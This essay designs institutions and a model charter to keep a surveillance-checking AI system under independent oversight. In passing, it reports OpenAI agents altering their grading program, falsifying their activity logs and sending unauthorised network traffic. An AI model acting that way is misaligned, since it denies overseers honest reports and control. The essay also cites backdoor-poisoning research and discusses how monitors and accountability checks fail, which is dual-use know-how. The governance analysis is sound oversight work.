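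Political pressure could also reach the private body through its supervisor. Thomas would build the supervisor from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, so the president would control its leadership. The supervisor would approve the private body's budget and rules and could veto governors before they took office. Thomas would restrict its power to edit rules by requiring reasons, public comment and court review. The minimum levy would limit how far it could cut the budget.

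### Objections to the FINRA model

Frazier, writing for the Cato Institute, doubts that such a body could stay private for long. Blocking a model's release stops a company from selling its product, and American courts let private bodies do that only under close government supervision. Loose supervision would invite lawsuits, but close supervision would bring back the delays and political control that the private form was meant to avoid, as has already happened in securities regulation.

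Frazier would instead create several specialised bodies, each under an agency that already knows the field. One for cyber risks, for example, might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The bodies could set standards and test models, but only the government could impose penalties or keep a model off the market. Frazier accepts that developers might try to fall under whichever body was most lenient, so he would have a common minimum standard apply across all the bodies. His plan makes it clearer who is responsible for each decision, but it offers little protection from politicians, because officials whom the president can dismiss would make the decisions that matter most to a company.

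In their article published by the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and colleagues accept the FINRA model as a reasonable start but worry about who pays. They compare it to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They also warn of "composition drift", in which public members of a board gradually acquire interests that conflict with the public's. Counting public and industry seats wouldn't reveal this.

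Nguyen and colleagues would separate funding, as well as seats, from industry. No industry money would go to the people who define what counts as safe. Companies could pay for shared testing equipment, but institutions with a record of public service would carry out the tests. Companies would also have to commit both money and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. At present, each company decides what outside testers may see, one release at a time. Since any update can change a model, Nguyen and colleagues would certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring rather than a single version.

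### California's bill and the White House accord

As introduced by state senator Jerry McNerney in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would gain a defence if someone sued over an injury or damaged property. The attorney general could withdraw a licence from a certifier that failed to do its job. But developers could choose among the certifiers, much as American savings banks could once choose their supervisor, so a strict certifier might lose business to a lenient one. The legislature didn't pass the bill in 2025, but it did pass SB 53, which makes large developers publish their safety frameworks.

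The federal government has adopted something much looser than the FINRA proposals. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, but it is voluntary, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. It doesn't stop a signatory from dismissing an auditor who asks for too much. The companies could still develop practices under the accord that a later statute makes compulsory.

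### Embedded evaluators

Two weeks before the accord, Dario Amodei had committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei pointed to bank supervision as a model, since supervisors have long worked inside the largest banks.

Rosenbacke and colleagues object that the plan puts evaluators inside AI companies, as supervisors work inside banks, but leaves out what makes supervisors effective. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor because it dislikes her findings. She can escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and the bank knows in advance what comes next. If the bank still refuses, she can freeze a product or block a dividend. An embedded evaluator who can only observe and publish has neither independent pay nor the power to stop anything. In October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues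 could find no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop it.

The paper's description of banking is a little flattering. Banks' fees fund some supervisors, and the Office of Thrift Supervision was lenient with its largest fee payer. Three of the people who wrote the paper also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in more review. But the central objection is sound, because an evaluator has a reason to be careful about what she publishes if the company can end her contract.

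An independent body would run a fund that pays evaluators, with contributions from all the participating laboratories. An evaluator would raise a concern first with a named senior person, then with the laboratory's board and then with the independent body, with a time limit at each step. Someone whom the laboratory can't dismiss could block a short list of actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting AI agents work outside a closed test environment.

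Even this would depend on evaluators understanding what they see. Engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside evaluator with the same access and the power to stop the agents might also have let them run.

A laboratory that accepts such a stop before its rivals do could fall behind them. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose putting the powers in a contract that takes effect only when an agreed number of laboratories have signed. They admit that a laboratory could still withdraw, or move the work abroad, if a stop threatened years of effort. They think a law will eventually have to replace the contract.

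## What carries over to a body that runs a protective AI system

A legislature writing a law for a protective AI system could copy most of the rules that protect central bankers' jobs, but it would have to write its own rules for the system's engineers, computers and updates.

Lumiere (2026), in *A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, copies almost all of the Federal Reserve's design. He proposes an American commission to certify advanced AI models. It would charge developers fees, and its seven members would serve staggered 14-year terms and be removable only for cause. Unlike the Fed's governors, they would elect their own chair. Lumiere argues that no president could fill a majority of the seats, but a two-term president could do so in his eighth year, as at the Fed. More seriously, the draft protects the commissioners but not the staff who would do the testing. Lumiere wrote that the plan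 would need a constitutional amendment if the Supreme Court ended for-cause protection for such boards. The Court largely ended it eleven weeks later in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

### Four differences from a central bank

The number of surveillance requests that a system flags is a much weaker measure of its success than the inflation rate is of a central bank's. If the number falls by half, the police may have started to follow the law, or the system may have stopped detecting violations. Someone has to reread a sample of the requests to find out which.

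A secret change is also harder to find in an AI system than in an interest rate. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. Larger models didn't need more malicious documents, across a range from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Security tools can spot an altered line of ordinary code, but they have no such line to find when a model learns the behaviour in training.

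An update to the AI system takes effect everywhere at once, as a change in interest rates does. Human reviewers make mistakes too, but they wouldn't all start making the same one at the same time. An interest rate, however, is visible to everybody, takes a year or two to have its full effect, and can be reversed at the committee's next meeting. A bad update can let an unlawful request through within minutes, and the police will still know what they read after the update is reversed.

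Finally, an AI system may influence the people who oversee it, which an interest rate cannot do. A busy board might well ask the system to summarise its own test results. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents altered the program that was grading them and falsified their own activity logs. Those agents were taking part in a cybersecurity test, so the incident is weak evidence about a system that reads police paperwork. Still, it takes little effort to have a separate program keep the logs and to let people write the test reports.

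### Which devices carry over

The table gives a verdict on each of the five devices. No published study has tested any of them on a body that runs a protective AI system, so every verdict involves some inference.

| Device | Verdict | Published support | What is inferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed terms | Carry over, but should be shorter | Studies of how long agency heads and central bank governors survive | The shorter length |
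| Removal for cause | Carries over unchanged, except in most US federal agencies | Court rulings in several countries | That it works equally well for this kind of body |
| Tenure protection | Needs adapting to cover engineers | Studies of agency heads and governors only | The extension to engineers |
| Boards with several members | Need adapting so that nobody can get round the vote | Experiments on group decisions; records of party balance | The technical locks |
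| Independent funding | Fails alone, because money may not buy computing power | Budget disputes at the CFPB and elsewhere | The computing guarantee |

The rule that officials can be removed only for cause carries over most easily because dismissal works the same way whatever the official was deciding. The rule should keep the official in office until a court has found cause.

Terms can be shorter if several institutions choose the members. If terms are staggered and last seven years, a government that appoints all seven members of a board fills four seats, a majority, in four years. If it appoints only three of the seven, it can't get a majority through appointments however long it governs. The legislature can then choose seven-year terms, which suit a fast-moving subject better than terms of ten or 14 years.

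### Protecting the engineers and limiting what they can do

No one below a central bank's committee can change the interest rate, whereas an engineer with the right password can change an AI system, as an xAI employee did with Grok's instructions. The engineer therefore needs protection from a boss or minister who wants an unapproved change, but protecting her would be dangerous if she could also alter the system alone.

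Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a good model for protecting people who object. They point to Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop the factory without being punished. They also propose that an outside supervisor keep the names of people who challenge a decision, so that junior staff can speak up safely.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend strict access control, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes that look for threats from insiders, all to limit what engineers can do. An operating body should be careful with the insider-threat programmes, because a hostile executive could use a search for disloyal staff to investigate an engineer who had refused an improper order. It would be safer to let the outside auditor run them.

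### Approving and testing an update

A board vote protects the system only if nobody can install a version that the board rejected. Digital signatures can help, because only the holder of a secret key can produce one, and it becomes invalid if anyone alters the signed file. The computers could load only versions that a board member, an engineer and an outside auditor had all signed. Someone who controlled the computers could still disable this check, so the auditor would need to inspect them too.

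Signatures establish that the version in use is the one the board approved, but not that it was safe to approve. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites research showing that AI rules apply mostly to the later stages of a system's life, when its main features are hard to undo. An operating body could avoid this by having its board vote twice on a large update. Before training, the board would approve the data and the criteria for passing the tests. After training, it would vote on the result. Medical researchers similarly commit to a definition of success before a trial so that nobody can change the definition later.

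Suppose the system checks 150,000 requests a year, and a hidden change makes it ignore 40 unlawful ones aimed at journalists. If judges reread a random 1 per cent of all requests, they have only about a 33 per cent chance of seeing any of the 40. Rereading 8 per cent raises the chance to about 96 per cent, but at ten minutes per request this takes 2,000 hours a year. Even then, a judge who finds one missed request may take it for an ordinary error.

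It is cheaper to run the old version beside the new one and have people read the requests where the two versions' decisions differ. If the old version would have caught all 40, all 40 will be among those requests. This method can't find a fault that both versions share. A backdoor may also stay inactive through a short trial, so the old version should keep running for about a year after the new one takes over, which roughly doubles the computing bill for that period.

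Approval can't be permanent, either. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that an overseer must be able to attach conditions to a system in use and suspend approval when the evidence behind that approval no longer holds.

### Guaranteed computing power

A central bank with enough money can hire economists and buy the computers it needs, but a well-funded operating body may still find that its supplier has no spare capacity, has doubled the price or has lost permission to provide the model. *Sovereign AI* (2025), which is about countries' control over AI, argues that spending on a model gives little control if either data or computing power lags behind. The same is probably true of a public body.

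The law could require enough computing capacity to check every request within a day. It shouldn't guarantee a fixed number of chips, because a new version of the system that needed twice as much computing per request would then check only half as many. The body would also need its own copy of the model's weights and a second data centre under a different owner.

The law must also settle what happens to requests when the system lacks the capacity to check them. They should wait, except in emergencies such as kidnappings. A funding cut would then slow down the police, which would give the interior minister a reason to oppose it. If unchecked requests could go ahead, the government would gain by underfunding the system. American law offers a model for the emergency exception, since investigators can begin some emergency wiretaps at once and apply for a court order within 48 hours.

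### When the board can't vote

When an ordinary regulator loses its quorum, the firms it regulates temporarily escape enforcement. The body that runs a protective AI system can avoid a similar gap in protection with a rule that the last approved version keeps running. A government that wants to weaken the system then gains little by emptying the board, because it needs a working board to approve the change.

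The danger is that the system becomes outdated. Police will request new kinds of data, parliament will amend the law, and hackers will find weaknesses that nobody has permission to fix. A government could speed this up by creating a new type of surveillance order that the old version can't interpret.

Two exceptions would limit the damage. Any request that the system doesn't recognise should go to a judge. And after six months without a quorum, a panel of judges could approve only security repairs and changes that a new statute requires. Those approvals would lapse a few months after the board regained its quorum unless it confirmed them. The system would still become somewhat outdated, because the panel couldn't approve a better model.

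### Rost's argument about failing checks

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Tony Rost gives a reason to doubt that any of these arrangements would work on a very capable system. He divides accountability into transparency, answerability and sanctions. A central bank publishes its minutes, its leaders explain themselves to legislators, and politicians can replace them when their terms end. These checks are fairly independent. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still ask questions, and if the answers are poor, politicians can still choose someone else.

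Rost argues that all three checks depend on the overseers' ability to judge performance for themselves. If they can't understand an AI system's reasoning, the checks fail together. Publishing the reasoning doesn't help, the overseers can't assess the system's explanations, and the system may be able to get around a punishment.

If three checks each fail one time in ten, independently of one another, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But if all three rely on the same tests, and those tests miss a fault one time in twenty, all three fail together at least one time in twenty.

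Rost's argument is theoretical and concerns a superintelligent system with authority over governments, which doesn't exist. He makes two concessions: he thinks sanctions are the easiest of the three to preserve, and he classes the failure of accountability as contingent, meaning that better technology might prevent it, though he suspects that this label understates the problem. He also raises the objection that his result is circular, because he applies standards from democratic theory to something defined as beyond human understanding. He replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, so they aren't rigged to fail everything. That answers the charge of rigging, but it doesn't show how far an ordinary AI system is from his extreme case.

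The surveillance system is quite far from it. A judge can do the same job, only more slowly. Even a judge who can't follow any of the system's reasoning can read a request and decide whether it was lawful. Sanctions also apply to people, and a court can remove a dishonest board member without understanding the model she approved.

However, a hidden change can make the three checks fail together, even in a system far simpler than a superintelligence. If the tests miss the change, the published results look good, the board gives honest but wrong answers, and parliament sees no reason to punish anyone. An engineer or supplier who knows what the tests leave out can make such a change.

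Rost suggests limiting such a system to fields where people can judge the outcomes, and using several systems that check one another. Such checks work only if the systems make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that models certifying other models lose the independence that makes a check informative, and recommends measuring independence instead of assuming it. Törnberg's *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) similarly argues that agreement among AI agents built on the same model may be little evidence that they are right.

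An auditor could measure independence by planting 100 unlawful requests among the real ones. If two testing systems each miss ten, about one request should get past both if their errors are independent. If they miss nine of the same requests, the second system catches only one that the first missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also favours checks that give the same answer every time, such as an ordinary program that confirms that a request names a valid court order. Even a clever model cannot change that program's answer by arguing with it.

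People should do some of the checking too. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe how NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software that astronauts' lives depend on. In the surveillance example, judges could reread randomly chosen requests, a second team could test each update with another company's model, and engineers could report directly to parliament. One of these checks might miss a fault, but all of them would be less likely to miss it.

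### Choosing a legal form

Board members of an ordinary American agency now have little protection from removal. The surveillance body's lawyers could argue that *Slaughter* doesn't apply, because that case concerned an agency that enforces the law against private parties, while the surveillance body would delay the government's own requests. The president's lawyers would reply that deciding when the police may act is also executive power, and they might well win.

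The Supreme Court accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions. A body that only read surveillance requests and reported to Congress would therefore be easier to defend in court, but it would lose the power to delay those requests. Attaching the system to the federal courts might preserve that power, since their judges serve for life and already approve wiretaps. This is an inference, and it is uncertain how the Supreme Court would rule.

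Congress could also protect the system instead of its operators. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists quorum and supermajority rules among the options still open to Congress, and warns that they may prevent an agency from acting at all. That is partly an advantage if the last approved version of the system keeps running. If an update needed five votes on a seven-member board and the law banned acting members, a president who dismissed all seven couldn't lawfully change the system until the Senate had confirmed five replacements. Nobody has tried this combination, and a president would probably argue that it unconstitutionally limits his control. The engineers would be a weak point because, according to the Congressional Research Service, *Slaughter* may also affect civil servants' protection from dismissal.

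A new body can't obtain the Fed's exception by copying the Fed's statute, because the Court relied on a history of independent central banking that began before the Constitution (Mayer Brown, 2026). AI oversight has no such history. Putting the system inside the Fed could endanger the Fed's own exception. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dissenters in *Slaughter* complained that the majority hadn't explained how closely the Fed must resemble its historical predecessors to keep the exception. Checking surveillance requests would make the Fed resemble them less.

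*Slaughter* doesn't apply to a private trust because its trustees aren't government officers. But the trust has no right to see police requests unless a law or contract gives it one, and a government can cancel a contract. If the trust's decisions were binding, it would probably also need the close government supervision that worries Frazier. A trust is better suited to running the second set of tests than to running the system.

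Other constitutions leave more room to protect officials from removal. The presidential power at issue in *Slaughter* is federal, so an American state could protect a body that checks the state's police if the state's constitution allowed it. In the European Union, the Court of Justice has enforced the terms of office of central bankers and data protection officials. But the EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so this protection may not extend to a body that reviews requests from intelligence agencies.

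A treaty organisation is the hardest for one government to control, because no single minister can dismiss its staff or rewrite its statute. But one member can still stop it from working. The World Trade Organization's appeals body needs three judges to hear a case, and every member must agree to each appointment. The United States blocked appointments, and in December 2019 the body became unable to hear new appeals. States would also hesitate to show foreigners their secret surveillance requests, and voters would find it very hard to correct a treaty body's mistakes.

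For the surveillance example, the best choice is probably a national body in a country whose courts can protect the body's members, with a separate trust to repeat the tests.

### A model charter

The following charter is invented for such a country. It combines rules with some published support and rules that are only inferred.

1. **Task.** The body runs an AI system that checks every surveillance request against the law. A flagged request waits for a judge. In an emergency, a judge may let the police start at once, and the system checks the request within 48 hours.
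2. **Board.** The government appoints three members, senior judges appoint two, and parliament appoints two by a two-thirds vote. Each member serves one seven-year term, and one term ends each year. At the start of each term, the appointer also names a reserve, who fills the seat if it falls vacant and serves until a successor arrives. Four members form a quorum.
3. **Removal.** Only a court may remove a member or reserve, for serious misconduct or incapacity. A member stays in office until the court rules, unless it suspends her on strong evidence that she is likely to misuse the system.
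4. **Staff.** Nobody may punish an engineer for refusing or reporting an unapproved change. Members, engineers and auditors may not work for a supplier for a year after they leave, and the body pays them during that year.
5. **Updates.** Every update needs four votes and three digital signatures. It needs five votes if tests show fewer flags in any category of request. The same five-vote rule covers cuts in computing power and shutdowns. During a shutdown, every request goes to a judge.
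6. **Tests.** The old version runs beside the new one for a month before release and a year afterwards. Judges reread random requests. An independent trust repeats the tests and publishes its results.
7. **Resources.** The treasury pays a sum set by formula on a fixed date. The body keeps a reserve of up to €40 million, a copy of the model, and enough computing power to check every request within a day. If capacity runs short, requests wait.
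8. **Lost quorum.** The last approved version keeps running. Unfamiliar requests go to a judge. After six months, three judges may approve security repairs and changes that a new law requires.
9. **Override.** The government may suspend the effect of flags in a named category by public order. The order ends after 21 days unless parliament extends it.

### Five attacks on the charter

Suppose a minister who wants to dismiss the chair searches her old expense claims and finds a mistake. Under the charter, he has to persuade a court to remove her, and she keeps voting while it considers the case. Even if he succeeds, her seat goes to a reserve whom the appointer chose before anyone knew about the dispute. The removal rule works in this case, and having a reserve already chosen means the minister gains less by breaking it. The charter gives much less protection against a criminal investigation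 that frightens the whole board.

The government could next try to deny the body a quorum by leaving its own three seats unfilled and persuading the reserves to resign. The four members whom the judges and parliament chose are still a quorum, and they are too few to cast the five votes needed to reduce the flags. Having separate appointers has protected the system, but improvements now require all four members to agree. If one falls ill and has no reserve, nobody can approve improvements and the system starts to become outdated.

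A funding cut is harder to resist because parliament can amend the formula. Suppose the body normally spends €25 million a year and parliament halves its income. The reserve covers the gap for a little over three years, perhaps long enough to reach an election. After that the body must dismiss staff or buy less computing power, and requests pile up. Because requests must wait for the check, the government comes under pressure to restore the money, but it may equally respond by abolishing the check. The funding rule therefore only delays this attack.

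The supplier has a more promising approach. It tells the engineers that support for the current model ends in 60 days, that there is no time to test the next one fully, and that it will be hiring in the spring. The ban on working for suppliers makes the job offer less tempting, and the signature requirement prevents a frightened engineer from installing the new model alone. Because the body has its own copy of the old model, the board can refuse the new one. The charter is weakest when the new model contains a fault that every test misses, because the board will approve it and all three people will sign.

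Using models from two suppliers would reduce the harm from a hidden fault in one of them, if a flag from either model were enough to hold a request. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), on AI in financial supervision, recommends a variety of components and vendors so that a supervisor can isolate a compromised part. But if each model wrongly flags 2 per cent of lawful requests and their errors are independent, adding the second model would raise the number of mistaken flags from about 3,000 a year to nearly 6,000, and judges would have to read them all.

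Finally, a bomb explodes in the capital, and the government demands an update that night to stop the flags on location records. The charter lets the board refuse without blocking the investigation. Police can begin urgent surveillance with a judge's approval, and the government can suspend the effect of the flags by public order. Neither requires anyone to retrain the system in a hurry. The board can therefore follow the rule on updates, but the time limit on the government's order depends on parliament, and Rost notes that emergency powers have often outlasted emergencies.

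### Correcting a mistaken or captured body

The charter also makes it hard for voters to remove a bad board, so they need reliable evidence that it is bad, some of which can come from judges' decisions. The government is right that the system's flags on demonstration requests waste time if judges approve 97 of every 100 flagged requests, but the board is right to keep the flags if judges reject 40. These figures should be public, and a board that rejects an update despite strong evidence for it should have to publish its reasons.

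A captured board is more likely to let through too many requests than too few. A count of flags won't reveal this, but the random rereading and the trust's tests might. Parliament should then be able to send any category of request straight to a judge by an ordinary majority. That threshold is safe because the change adds a human check and removes nothing. A hostile majority could misuse this power to overload the judges with paperwork, so the law should make parliament pay for the extra judges.

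Removing a check should be harder. Under an override, the system would keep flagging requests in the named category, but the flags would no longer delay them. Engineers wouldn't have to alter the model, so ending the override would restore the protection at once. Everyone could also count the flagged requests that went ahead, and judges could review them later.

The order would follow the Canadian model, and the minister would also publish the reasons and the board's reply. Outside emergencies, the order should cover only records created after its publication. Extensions could follow South Africa's constitution, under which a state of emergency lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members and any later one needs 60 per cent. Under the same rule, a government could act quickly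 in a real crisis but would need wider agreement to continue. This keeps the main advantage of Lohmann's override, which is that a government can use it when the stakes are high enough to justify what it loses by doing so.

The override should also be rehearsed every year. Rost warns that a formal power to override means little without the practical ability to use it. The body could run the drill on invented requests, with the auditor watching, and publish how long it took.

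An override deals with one category at a time, so it can't fix a fully captured board. Parliament needs a way to replace all seven members, but a simple majority vote would let any new government do so in its first week. Sweden changes its constitution by passing the same text twice, with a general election between the votes. A similar rule for dismissing the whole board would give voters a say before the dismissal took effect. It would also leave a captured board in office for months or years, but parliament could meanwhile send the requests the board was mishandling to judges.
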